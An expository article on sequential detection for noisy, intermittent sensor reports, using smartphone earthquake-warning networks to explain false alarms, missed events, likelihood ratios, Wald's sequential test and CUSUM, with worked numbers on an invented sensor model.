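# Sequential detection from noisy, intermittent sensor reports: controlling false alarms and missed events

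## What a warning system has to decide

Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that studies rules for deciding, as each piece of data arrives, whether to act or keep waiting. It began in factories. As Halme and Koivunen recount in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Walter Shewhart proposed that inspectors raise an alarm the first time a measurement fell outside preset limits. E. S. Page later suggested adding up past measurements as well, which catches small faults sooner. From the 1950s on, after Abraham Wald's work on sequential analysis, mathematicians looked for the best possible rule. People now use the same theory to detect epidemics, failing machines, computer network break-ins and earthquakes.

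*A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (Finazzi and Fassò, 2015) describes the Earthquake Network, a volunteer project that uses smartphones as crude seismometers. A phone starts monitoring once it is charging, lying still and calibrated. It then sends the project's server an "active" signal every 30 minutes, and a vibration signal whenever its accelerometer picks up shaking. Most of that shaking has nothing to do with earthquakes, and each phone sends around 30 false signals a day. In Santiago de Chile, the server received about 18,600 vibration signals over three days in February 2015, roughly two every half minute, and at times as many as 14 in half a minute with no earthquake. The number of phones monitoring there averaged 183, but it fell to around 50 at some hours and rose above 400 at others. When a burst of signals comes in, the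 server has to decide whether to warn a city of six million people immediately or wait a few seconds for more signals, which makes a mistake less likely but shortens the warning time.

### The parts of the problem

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, divide every problem of this kind into a random process under observation, a moment at which its statistical behaviour changes, and a decision maker who tries to detect the change. A sensor is anything that observes the world and sends messages, called reports, about it. The fusion centre receives all the reports and decides whether to raise the alarm. While nothing is happening, reports follow the quiet distribution, f₀, which gives the probability of each possible report. During an event, they follow the event distribution, f₁. The change point is the moment, unknown to the fusion centre, at which reports switch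 from f₀ to f₁.

The simplest sensor that has all these features sends either a 1, for "something unusual", or a 0, for "nothing unusual". Suppose that it sends a 1 with probability 0.1 when all is quiet and with probability 0.4 during an event. Both numbers are invented, and nearly all the arithmetic from here on uses them. The form of the model is realistic, though. In the Community Seismic Network, a project at Caltech, phones and cheap accelerometers send the server a short message called a "pick" when they sense unusual shaking, and the designers describe each sensor by its true-positive and false-positive rates. The messages are short to limit traffic. A million phones sending raw acceleration data would transmit 30 terabytes a day, according to the project's article *Community Sense and Response Systems*.

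It is a poor sensor. Even during a real event it sends a 0 six times out of ten.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a warning when no event is under way. A missed detection is an event that brings no warning, or one too late to be useful. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, wrote that these two sources of error "can rarely be eliminated completely". They compared the choice to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or to acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. They thought mathematics can show how to control and minimise the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

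A system can avoid all false alarms by never warning, but it will then miss every event. Suppose the fusion centre collects ten reports from the 0.1/0.4 sensors every minute and warns if enough of them are 1s. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a missed event.

| Warn if the ten reports contain at least | False alarm, per quiet minute | Event missed in a given minute | False alarms per quiet day |
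|---|---|---|---|
| two 1s | 26.4% | 4.6% | 380 |
| three 1s | 7.0% | 16.7% | 101 |
| four 1s | 1.3% | 38.2% | 18 |
| five 1s | 0.16% | 63.3% | 2.4 |

Each step down the table trades false alarms for missed events. A batch with exactly three 1s can occur in a quiet minute or during an event, and the fusion centre cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must either warn in both or stay silent in both. With a fixed amount of data, moving the warning threshold therefore lowers one error rate and raises the other.

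Collecting more reports lowers the chances of both a false alarm and a miss. With twenty reports and a warning at five or more 1s, the chance of a false alarm is 4.3% and the chance of a miss is 5.1%, both lower than under the three-1s rule. But collecting twenty reports takes twice as many sensors or twice as much time. The last column of the table shows that even a 1.3% chance of a false alarm leads to many false alarms when the system makes 1,440 decisions a day.

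When reports keep arriving, a system that is more cautious about raising an alarm takes longer to detect a change. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a reading whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. That shift is too small to see on a plot. With its alarm threshold at 2, their detector caught the change 60 samples after it happened. With a threshold of 1, it would have caught the change much sooner, but it would already have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

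Which error deserves priority depends on whom it affects. Finazzi and Fassò put false alarms first, because too many of them make people abandon the network. Massoda Tchoussi and Finazzi (2022), in *A statistical approach for controlling the probability of false alarm*, hold that both errors undermine people's trust, and that the network is more likely to miss an earthquake when few phones are monitoring. Together, these points suggest that false alarms can lead to missed earthquakes, because a volunteer system that warns too freely loses the phones it needs for detection.

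### What one report is worth

The likelihood ratio of a report x is the probability of that report if the event is under way, divided by its probability if it is not:

L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

In the example, a 1 has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a 0 has a ratio of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. If the reports are independent, the likelihood ratio of a series is the product of the ratios of its reports, so the series 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 has a ratio of 4 × 4 × (2/3)³, or about 4.74. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other way of scoring the data gives a better choice between two known distributions.

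Sums are easier to follow than products, so analysts usually take natural logarithms. A 1 then adds ln 4 = 1.386 to the evidence for an event, and a 0 subtracts 0.405. The five reports above add up to 2 × 1.386 − 3 × 0.405 = 1.56, which is the logarithm of 4.74. The evidence stays level when about 23% of reports are 1s, rises when the share is higher, and falls when it is lower.

A likelihood ratio of 4.74 means that the reports multiply the earlier odds of an event by 4.74, not that the odds are now 4.74 to 1. If events are so rare that the odds at a given moment were 1 to 10,000, these five reports raise them to about 1 to 2,100. This is the main reason a detector of rare events needs far more evidence than intuition suggests.

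The zeros matter as much as the ones. Suppose 14 phones in Santiago send a vibration signal, and phones behave like the example's sensors (their real rates differ). If 51 phones are on duty, the other 37 are in effect sending zeros, and the evidence is 14 × 1.386 − 37 × 0.405 = +4.4, in favour of an earthquake. If 416 are on duty, the same 14 signals give about −144, which is against an earthquake. The Earthquake Network's phones send "active" signals so that the server can tell which phones are on duty. A phone that is on duty and detects no vibration lowers the evidence, while a phone that is switched off should not change it.

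### Information per report

A single report can mislead, so what counts over time is the average. During an event a report adds, on average,

0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = +0.311

and while all is quiet it adds

0.1 × 1.386 − 0.9 × 0.405 = −0.226

The first of these averages is the information per report, formally called the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, also lists an older name, "information for discrimination". Xie and colleagues state that for any two different distributions, the average log-likelihood ratio is negative before the change and positive after it. The running total therefore tends to fall in quiet times and start rising when an event begins. The two rates can differ, and here the total tends to rise somewhat faster during an event than it falls beforehand.

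Information per report lets us compare very different sensors. In the simulation above, where the average moved by a tenth of the noise, each sample carries 0.1²/2 = 0.005 units. One yes-or-no report from the example's poor sensor carries as much information as about 62 such samples. Reducing a detailed reading to a single bit cannot add information and usually loses some. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, when false alarms must be very rare, a sensor's best threshold between reporting 0 and 1 is the one that keeps the most information in the result.

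During an event, the standard deviation of one report's contribution is 0.88, nearly three times its mean. After ten reports the expected total is 3.1 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so a real event will quite often produce little evidence. After a hundred reports the expected total is 31 with a standard deviation of 9. The mean grows in proportion to the number of reports, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, and every detection method depends on this difference.

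### Independence

Adding up the evidence this way assumes that, once we know whether an event is under way, the probability of a report does not depend on any other report, whether from the same sensor a minute ago or from the sensor next to it. The event itself can still make reports rise and fall together, but the assumption excludes any other common cause.

If five phones lie on one table and somebody bumps into it, the fusion centre receives five 1s. Treating them as independent, it multiplies five likelihood ratios of 4 to get 1,024. But all five reports come from the same bump, so the correct ratio is closer to 4.

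Researchers disagree about how far real sensors satisfy the independence assumption. Massoda Tchoussi and Finazzi, who model the errors in the times at which phones respond to a seismic wave, call it realistic because phones share no clock and each one's response depends on local conditions, such as the floor of the building it is on. Halme and Koivunen also find it reasonable to treat the noise at separate locations as independent, though they allow that the signals may be correlated. The Community Seismic Network's designers call the assumption strong and say that it fails in many practical applications.

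A false alarm described in Massoda Tchoussi and Finazzi's paper also suggests that false signals can have a common cause. On 25 September 2022, the Earthquake Network announced an earthquake near Acapulco, Mexico, after 108 phones responded, but no earthquake had occurred. Nine days later, it detected a real earthquake near Genoa with only 21 phones. The paper does not explain what set off the 108 phones. At Finazzi and Fassò's rate of 30 false signals a day, a phone has about a 0.35% chance of sending one in any ten seconds, the window the network uses. For 108 phones to do so by chance in the same window, about 31,000 would have to be on duty within 30 kilometres, so a common cause seems much more likely.

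Assuming independence also makes the mathematics easier. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that without it, finding the best rules for the sensors and the fusion centre together is computationally intractable, even for a single yes-or-no decision. Part of the assumption's popularity surely comes from this rather than from how sensors behave.

### What the classical theory takes for granted

The classical results on how few errors, or how little delay, a system can achieve rest on independence and on several other conditions:

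- The fusion centre knows both distributions exactly. *Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array* (2008) makes this explicit in a footnote. For the quiet distribution it is often fair, since events are rare and there is plenty of time to estimate it. The event distribution is harder. Strong earthquakes are so infrequent that hardly anyone has data on how a particular phone behaves in one. Recent work tries to do without it: Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, assume only a family of possible event distributions and design for the least favourable member.
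- The event reaches every sensor at the same moment and with the same force. The slower seismic waves travel at about 4.5 kilometres a second, so they take nearly seven seconds to cross 30 kilometres, and sensors crowd together where people live.
- Every sensor reports at every time step, and the report arrives at once. *FAST* (2026), a paper on choosing what to measure, observes that classical work generally takes full availability for granted. Veeravalli and Banerjee listed reports that arrive out of step, because of network delays, among the open problems of 2012.
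- The set of sensors is fixed. Santiago's, as the figures above show, could vary eightfold.
- Every sensor is sound and honest, so that a 1 always arrives at the rate of 0.1 or 0.4 and never because somebody wants an alarm. A sensor that may send anything at all, including reports chosen to mislead, is called Byzantine, and no likelihood ratio describes it.
- The event, once begun, does not end. Finazzi and Fassò decided against the standard change-point methods partly for this reason: those methods suit permanent changes, and they were looking for a burst of signals about 30 seconds long.

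## The Neyman-Pearson lemma and Wald's sequential test

Suppose for now that all of those conditions hold, and that the fusion centre has a fixed batch of twenty reports and must decide whether to warn. Any decision rule is equivalent to a list of the batches that trigger a warning. There are 2²⁰ possible batches, about a million, and any subset of them could be the list. In 1933 Neyman and Pearson showed how to find the best list without searching through every subset.

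### The lemma and its proof

Decide first how high a false-alarm probability is tolerable. Among all rules that stay within that limit, the one that misses the fewest events is to warn when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) ≥ t

where x is now the whole batch and t is the threshold at which false alarms just use up the allowance.

The proof is short. Let W be the set of batches on which this rule warns, and let V be the set for some rival rule whose false-alarm probability is no higher. Both rules warn on the batches that W and V share, so only the rest can make a difference. Call the remaining parts "W only" and "V only". Every batch in W only has f₁ ≥ t·f₀, and every batch in V only has f₁ < t·f₀, because otherwise it would belong to W. Writing P₀ for probabilities in quiet times and P₁ for probabilities during an event,

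P₁(W only) ≥ t·P₀(W only) ≥ t·P₀(V only) ≥ P₁(V only)

The middle step holds because the rival V has no more false alarms than W. So W catches at least as many events as any such V.

Cosma Shalizi's blog post *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains the same result by treating false alarms as a budget. Adding a batch x to the list uses f₀(x) of the budget and adds f₁(x) in detections. The best strategy is to add the batches with the most detection per unit of false alarm first, and stop when the budget runs out. The threshold t then gives the trade-off between false alarms and a little more detection.

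This also explains why the ratio matters rather than, say, the difference f₁ − f₀. The example's sensors send a 1 with probability 0.1 in quiet and 0.4 in an event. The chance of exactly five 1s in twenty reports is 7.5% in an event and 3.2% in quiet. The chance of exactly twelve 1s is 3.5% in an event and about 1 in 18 million in quiet. Ranking by difference puts five 1s ahead of twelve, even though raising an alarm on twelve 1s adds almost no false alarms.

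Plausible rules can be much worse than the best one. If the fusion centre warns whenever it sees three 1s in a row in the twenty reports, it has a false-alarm probability of 1.6% and misses 44% of events. If it warns at six or more 1s in any order, it has a false-alarm probability of 1.1% and misses 12.6%. Neyman and Pearson gave an example closer to the statistical practice of their day, in which the aim is to detect a doubling of the spread from five measurements whose true average is known. With a 1% false-alarm limit, a test based on the usual sample variance misses the doubling 49% of the time. The best test measures the spread around the known average and misses it 42% of the time.

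### The trade-off curve

For the example's sensors, a batch of twenty reports with k 1s has a likelihood ratio of 4ᵏ × (2/3)²⁰⁻ᵏ. Only the number of 1s matters, and each 1 that replaces a 0 multiplies the ratio by six. Every best rule therefore has the form "warn at c or more 1s", and varying c traces the whole curve.

| Warn if the twenty reports contain at least | Likelihood ratio of exactly that many 1s | False alarm | Missed event | Share of alarms that are real, at one event per 10,000 batches |
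|---|---|---|---|---|
| four 1s | 0.39 | 13.3% | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| five 1s | 2.3 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| six 1s | 14 | 1.1% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| seven 1s | 84 | 0.24% | 25.0% | 3% |
| eight 1s | 505 | 0.042% | 41.6% | 12% |
| nine 1s | 3,031 | 0.006% | 59.6% | 40% |
| ten 1s | 18,184 | 0.0007% | 75.5% | 77% |

The likelihood ratio also gives the number of points of misses added for each point of false alarms removed along the curve. Raising the threshold from five 1s to six removes 3.2 percentage points of false alarms and adds 7.5 points of misses, and 7.5/3.2 is 2.3, the ratio in the row for five. Raising it from six to seven adds 14 points of misses for each point of false alarms removed, and the ratio keeps rising further down the table.

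If the allowed false-alarm rate falls between two rows of the table, the fusion centre can decide at random in the borderline case. For example, always warning at six or more 1s, and warning half the time at exactly five, gives 2.7% false alarms and 8.8% misses. Few real systems would use this kind of randomisation.

### Where to put the threshold

The lemma gives the shape of the rule and leaves the false-alarm allowance to whoever runs the system. Costs and base rates can settle it. Suppose a false alarm costs C_false and a miss costs C_miss. Having seen the reports, the fusion centre expects to lose C_false times the probability of quiet if it warns, and C_miss times the probability of an event if it does not. Warning is cheaper when the odds of an event, after the reports, exceed C_false / C_miss. Those odds are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the rule becomes: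 warn when

L(x) > (odds against an event beforehand) × (C_false / C_miss)

This is again a likelihood-ratio threshold. The lecture notes *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) distinguish two versions of the lemma, one with losses and prior probabilities and one without.

Suppose one batch in 10,000 contains an event, so the odds against an event are 9,999 to 1. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 10, and the fusion centre should warn at six or more 1s. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 9,999, and the centre should warn only at ten 1s, which misses three events out of four. The calculation can also be reversed to find how much worse than a false alarm a miss must be to justify a given warning rule. Warning at five or more 1s, for example, is right only for someone who thinks a miss is between about 4,300 and 25,700 times as bad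 as a false alarm. Many operators have presumably picked thresholds without considering whether they agree with the implied ratio.

The last column of the table shows the other consequence of rare events. At five or more 1s, the detector catches 95% of events and gives a false alarm in only 4.3% of quiet batches, but about 0.2% of its alarms (one in 456) are real. This is due to the rarity of events, not a fault in the detector. Quiet batches outnumber batches with an event 9,999 to 1, so even a 4.3% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

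Neyman and Pearson thought that no test based on probability could show whether one particular hypothesis is true, so they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not go wrong too often in the long run. They also doubted the use of prior probabilities, since one can seldom put exact numbers on them. This objection is weaker for earthquakes, because catalogues give a fair idea of how often the ground shakes. It is much stronger for an event that has never happened before, where a chosen false-alarm allowance has to take the place of the prior probability.

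### When the strength of the event is unknown

The lemma compares two fully specified distributions, but in some problems the same rule is best against many event distributions at once. Neyman and Pearson showed this for normally distributed measurements whose average may have risen by an unknown amount. It also holds for the example's sensors, because more 1s mean a higher likelihood ratio whenever the rate of 1s during an event is above 0.1. "Warn at five or more" therefore remains the best rule with 4.3% false alarms, but its miss rate depends on the rate of 1s during an event. If an event raises that rate only to 0.2, the rule misses 63% of events instead of 5%. The threshold based on costs also depends on that rate, because it uses the value of the likelihood ratio and not just how it ranks the outcomes.

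If an event might either raise or lower the rate, there is no single best rule. Some disasters, for example, silence sensors instead of triggering them. The best rule for detecting a rise warns when there are many 1s, and the best rule for detecting a fall warns when there are few. A rule that does both is worse than the first at detecting a rise and worse than the second at detecting a fall. Neyman and Pearson proposed comparing f₀ with the most favourable of the possible event distributions. They called the result a good rule but did not claim it was the best.

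### Why repeating the test fails

So far the fusion centre has made a single decision, but a warning system has to decide repeatedly. If the sensors supply twenty reports a minute, the rule with a 4.3% false-alarm probability runs 1,440 times a day and gives about 62 false alarms. A quiet hour has only a 7% chance of passing without one. To reduce false alarms to one a month, the fusion centre would have to require ten 1s before raising an alarm, and it would then miss three quarters of the events it examines.

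Another way to repeat a test is to keep all the data and test again after each new report. This seems more economical but is worse, because even when there is no event, a count of 1s checked after every report is certain to rise two standard deviations above its quiet average eventually. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about this back to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extra-sensory perception. The paper also cites a study that claimed benefits from "power posing". Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion, and recalled running 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

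A fixed batch can require more reports than the decision needs. If the first eight reports are all 1s, the likelihood ratio is already above 65,000, but a test with a fixed batch of twenty still collects twelve more.

### Wald's test

During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis brought Abraham Wald a problem from the US Navy, which was comparing two designs of projectile by firing them in pairs and wanted to know how to run the trial. Wald's answer was to let the evidence decide when to stop. His sequential probability ratio test updates the likelihood ratio after every report and compares it with two boundaries, A below 1 and B above 1:

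- if the ratio reaches B, stop and warn;
- if it falls to A, stop and declare that all is quiet;
- otherwise, take another report.

Let α be the acceptable probability of a false alarm and β the acceptable probability of a miss. Wald's boundaries are B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 1%, the boundaries are 99 and 1/99, or about +4.6 and −4.6 in natural logarithms. The sequence 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 has a total of 1.56, which is between the boundaries, so the fusion centre waits for another report. If the next three reports are all 1s, the total rises to 2.94, 4.33 and then 5.72, which is above the upper boundary, so the centre issues a warning after eight reports. It can issue a warning after as few as four reports if all are 1s, but it needs at least twelve reports, all 0s, to give the all-clear.

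The bounds on the errors come from an argument much like the proof of the lemma. Every sequence of reports that ends in a warning has a likelihood ratio of at least B when the test stops, so it is at least B times as probable in an event as in quiet. Summing over these sequences shows that the probability of a warning in an event is at least B times the probability of a false alarm. The probability of a warning cannot exceed 1, so the probability of a false alarm cannot exceed 1/B. The same reasoning at the lower boundary shows that the probability of a miss is at most A.

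Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two errors together stay below α + β, so one of them may exceed its own limit. Lehmann (2012), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, a reprinted textbook chapter, treats the excess as negligible when both limits are between 1% and 10%. Both are right, for different uses. With 1% limits, the false-alarm probability can be at most 1.01%, but in a trial that allows 5% false alarms and 20% misses, it could reach 6.25%, and a regulator might well object. Setting B = 1/α and A = β keeps each error within its own limit but makes the test slightly longer. For 1% limits, the boundary on the log-likelihood ratio moves only from 4.595 to 4.605.

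### Why looking after every report does no harm

The false-alarm bound already covers every look, because the sum runs over all the sequences that ever end in a warning. A second argument shows why repeated looks don't break this bound, even though they would raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test. In quiet times, the next report multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 with probability 0.1 and by 2/3 with probability 0.9, so the average factor is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because the f₀ in the denominator cancels against the f₀ in the average, leaving the sum of f₁, which is 1.

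So the likelihood ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets at fair odds that an event is under way. No way of deciding when to leave the table can raise the average wealth above 1. Suppose the gambler leaves on reaching 100 coins. If that happens with probability p, the average is at least 100p, and therefore p is at most 1/100. In general,

P₀(the likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

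This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939 as a theorem about gamblers' ruin. Unlike an ordinary test, it bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. Ramdas and colleagues build a general theory on the betting picture, in which the gambler's wealth is an example of an e-value, an evidence score that averages at most 1 when nothing is happening. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, emphasise that the same argument works with the roles exchanged. During an event, f₀/f₁ averages 1, which bounds the misses.

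After a hundred quiet reports, the likelihood ratio is typically around one in ten billion, and its average stays at 1 only because very rare sequences have enormous values.

Ville's inequality also allows a test with no lower boundary, which never gives the all-clear and continues until the ratio reaches 1/α. Fischer and Ramdas describe this version, called a test of power one because it is certain to warn eventually if the event distribution applies. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) gives the average time to a warning as about the logarithm of the threshold divided by the information per report. For the example's sensors, with 0.311 units per report, that is about 15 reports for a 1% false-alarm limit and 44 for a limit of one in a million, so each tenfold cut in the limit adds only about seven reports.

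### How many reports it takes

For the test with both boundaries, Wald's equation gives the average number of reports as the average total evidence when the test stops, divided by the average evidence per report. If the test always stopped exactly on a boundary, then with 1% errors the total during an event would end at +4.6 in 99% of cases and at −4.6 in 1%, an average of 4.50. Dividing by 0.311, the average evidence per report during an event, gives about 14 reports. In quiet times the total would end at −4.50 on average and each report contributes −0.226 on average, so the test would take about 20 reports.

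A fixed batch needs at least 42 reports to keep both error rates at or below 1%. With 42 reports, warning when ten or more are 1s gives 0.7% false alarms and 0.9% misses. Wald's test reaches a decision with about a third as many reports during an event and about half as many in quiet times.

These figures of 14 and 20 are lower limits. Any procedure with 1% errors must gather at least 4.50 units of evidence on average before it can stop. Among events that end in a warning, the average of f₀/f₁ when the test stops is α/(1 − β), by the definition of the two errors. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of ln(f₁/f₀) is then at least ln((1 − β)/α). A similar bound applies to events that end in an all-clear. A test reaches these limits only if the total is the same every time it stops on a given side. Real tests overshoot the boundary, since a 1 adds 1.386 at once, and *Instance-dependent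 sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that the gap between Wald's test and the limit measures how much this overshoot varies.

Lehmann gives exact figures for a test on reports that are 1 with probability 0.05 in quiet and 0.17 in an event, with targets of 5% false alarms and 10% misses. The formula gives averages of 30 reports in quiet and 25 in an event. The true averages are 31.4 and 30.0, compared with 57 for a fixed batch. Because of the overshoot, the true false-alarm probability is 3.1%, below the 5% target. Boundaries found by trial and error raise it to 4.6% and cut the average in an event to 26.1 reports.

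Fischer and Ramdas recover some of this waste without trial and error. Evidence beyond the boundary is useless, so they cap the likelihood ratio at the boundary and raise the factor for a 0 to compensate. Suppose the boundary is 100 and the ratio stands at 50. A 1 would multiply the ratio by 4 and take it to 200, but a factor of 2 is enough to reach the boundary. With that smaller factor, the average factor in quiet times is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.8. Raising the factor for a 0 from 0.67 to 0.89 brings the average back to 1, and a 0 then takes the ratio from 50 to 44 instead of 33. With a single boundary, the adjusted test never stops later than the original, and the bound on false alarms still holds.

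### In what sense the test is the best possible

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test, sequential or not, whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of a given Wald test needs fewer reports on average, either in quiet times or during an event. Such a test therefore cannot shorten the average in one state by accepting a longer one in the other.

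Lehmann proves this by assigning a loss to each report and each kind of error, and by assuming some prior probability of an event. After any number of reports, the losses already incurred are fixed and the supply of future reports is as large as ever, so only the current probability of an event differs from the start. The rule that minimizes expected total loss therefore depends only on that probability. It warns when the probability is high enough, gives the all-clear when it is low enough, and otherwise takes another report. Because the probability increases with the likelihood ratio, this rule amounts to two fixed boundaries on the ratio, which is Wald's test. Lehmann then shows that for any pair of boundaries and any prior probability, some choice of losses makes exactly those boundaries optimal. A rival test with no larger error probabilities and fewer reports on average in either state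 would have a smaller expected loss for some prior, contradicting that optimality.

The theorem requires both distributions to be known and the reports to be independent and identically distributed. Without the second condition, the evidence is no longer a sum of independent steps with the same distribution, and the situation after ten reports may differ from the start in more than the evidence accumulated. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a test with two boundaries is then not optimal in general. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981 that for a wide range of dependent data, the average number of reports Wald's test needs comes close to the minimum as the permitted error probabilities shrink towards zero. The error bounds hold more widely than the optimality. If the fusion centre computes the probability of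 each report given all the earlier ones, the betting argument still proves the bounds for dependent reports. If it wrongly treats the reports as independent, it loses both the bounds and the optimality.

The theorem also covers only the two distributions named in advance. If the true distribution lies between them, the evidence drifts little in either direction, and the test can take a long time. With the example's sensors, the worst case is a rate of 1s near 23%, where the test averages about 44 reports, including overshoot, compared with 42 for the fixed batch. In a similar case from Lehmann, telling a rate of 0.4 from a rate of 0.6 with error probabilities of 0.5% takes 160 reports in a fixed batch, while Wald's test averages 170 when the true rate is 0.5. A weak earthquake, or a strong but distant one, is an intermediate case of this kind.

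### An event that begins midway

Wald's test suits a factory inspector because a crate of goods is either sound or faulty from the first item inspected. It also suits *AgentAssay* (2026), which runs a changed AI agent through repeated pass/fail trials to see whether the change made it worse, because the agent stays the same from the first trial on. A warning system differs because it starts with no event present, and if an event occurs, it begins partway through the stream of reports.

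With both boundaries, the test gives an all-clear after about 20 quiet reports and stops. With only the upper boundary, it continues and the total keeps falling by about 0.226 per report, so a longer quiet period means a longer delay in detecting the event that follows. After 500 quiet reports the total is about −113, and an event that begins then needs about 378 reports to raise it to +4.6. At twenty reports a minute, 25 quiet minutes would delay the warning by about 19 minutes, and an earthquake would be long over by then.

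The fusion centre could start a new test after each all-clear. In quiet times each test lasts about a minute and has up to a 1% chance of ending in a false alarm, so there could be as many as 14 false alarms a day. A higher upper boundary can reduce that number. A subtler problem is that an event may begin after the current test has already gathered evidence for quiet, so the event's first reports only cancel that evidence. The earlier evidence was correct when it arrived, but it has no bearing on whether an event has begun since. Raising the lower boundary to zero solves this problem, because the total restarts from zero whenever it would turn negative and so never carries net evidence for quiet. The resulting detector is CUSUM.

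## CUSUM: detecting a change that starts at an unknown time

E. S. Page published CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954. Page arrived at it by intuition, and the proof that no other rule is faster in the worst case came only in 1986.

### From the running total to the detector

Let S be the running total of the log-likelihood ratios, as in Wald's test but with no boundaries. S drifts down until the change point and then drifts up, so its lowest point lies close to when the event began.

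What matters is how far S has climbed since that lowest point:

W = S − (lowest value of S so far)

The fusion centre does not have to store the history to compute this. If a new report leaves S above its old minimum, W changes by that report's log-likelihood ratio. If the report takes S to a new minimum, W is zero. Both cases fit in one line:

W = max(0, previous W + ln L(x)), starting from W = 0

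The centre raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The table shows the procedure applied to twelve reports, where a 1 adds 1.386 and a 0 subtracts 0.405.

| Report | Value | Running total S | Lowest S so far | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.81 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.81 | 0.58 |
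| 6 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.81 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | −1.05 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.34 | −1.05 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.07 | −1.05 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.32 | −1.05 | 2.37 |
| 11 | 1 | 2.71 | −1.05 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 4.09 | −1.05 | 5.14 |

With a threshold of 5, CUSUM raises the alarm at report 12. The isolated 1 at report 3 raised W briefly, but the four 0s that followed brought it back to zero. W was last at zero after report 7, so the estimated start of the event is report 8.

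That estimate comes from the fact that W can also be read as a maximum-likelihood calculation. W equals the largest sum of the evidence from any possible starting moment to now, or zero if every sum is negative. So, in effect, the procedure re-estimates the change point after each report.

The reset removes the long delay in Wald's test after a quiet spell. W is zero after about 59% of quiet reports and small after most of the others, so it reaches 4.6 about 14 reports after an event starts, no matter how long the quiet lasted.

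### The average run length

The reset also has a drawback. Wald's test can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm only because its total keeps falling during quiet periods. W can't fall below zero, and each time it rises from zero it has a small chance of reaching h before it returns. Over an endless quiet period it is certain to reach h eventually, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is always 1 and isn't a useful measure here.

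Page instead measured how long a detector runs before a false alarm. The average run length, or ARL, is the mean number of reports until the detector raises a false alarm when no change occurs. At twenty reports a minute, an ARL of 10,000 means a false alarm about every eight hours on average, and an ARL of a million means one about every 35 days. The next section discusses how much such an average guarantees.

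There is a simple way to choose a threshold that secures a given ARL. Take the likelihood ratio of the reports from moment k to now, and add these ratios up over all possible starting moments k. Call the sum R. In quiet times each new report multiplies the existing ratios by a factor that averages 1, and it also opens one more starting moment, which adds a further 1 on average. So R grows by exactly 1 per report on average, and R minus the number of reports is a fair game. Stopping a fair game at the CUSUM alarm leaves it fair, so the mean time to that alarm equals the mean value of R when it comes. R includes the ratio for the best-supported starting moment, which at the alarm is at least eʰ. Therefore

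ARL ≥ eʰ

and a threshold of h = ln(ARL) is always enough. An ARL of 10,000 needs a threshold of 9.2, and an ARL of a million needs 13.8.

### Measuring the delay

The delay depends on when the event starts and on the value of W at that moment. Gary Lorden and Moshe Pollak proposed different ways to summarise it in one number. Lorden's measure takes the worst-case change point and the worst-case reports before it, then averages the delay over the reports that follow. Pollak's also takes the worst-case change point, but averages over the earlier reports as well, given that they have not already caused an alarm. Lorden's figure is always at least as large as Pollak's.

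Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a later interpretation by George Moustakides, in which an adversary chooses when the change happens. Lorden's figure is the right one if the adversary sees the reports and triggers the change when the detector will be slowest to respond. Pollak's is right if the adversary knows how the detector performs but cannot see the data. An earthquake's timing doesn't depend on the reports or the detector, so both figures are cautious for earthquakes. An intruder on a computer network might be closer to Lorden's case.

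In CUSUM, W cannot go below zero, so the detection delay is longest when an event starts while W is zero. Monitoring also begins with W at zero, so simulating an event that starts with the first report gives the worst-case delay without a search over all change points and histories.

From zero, W climbs by about the information per report each time. Reaching ln(ARL) then takes

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / (information per report)

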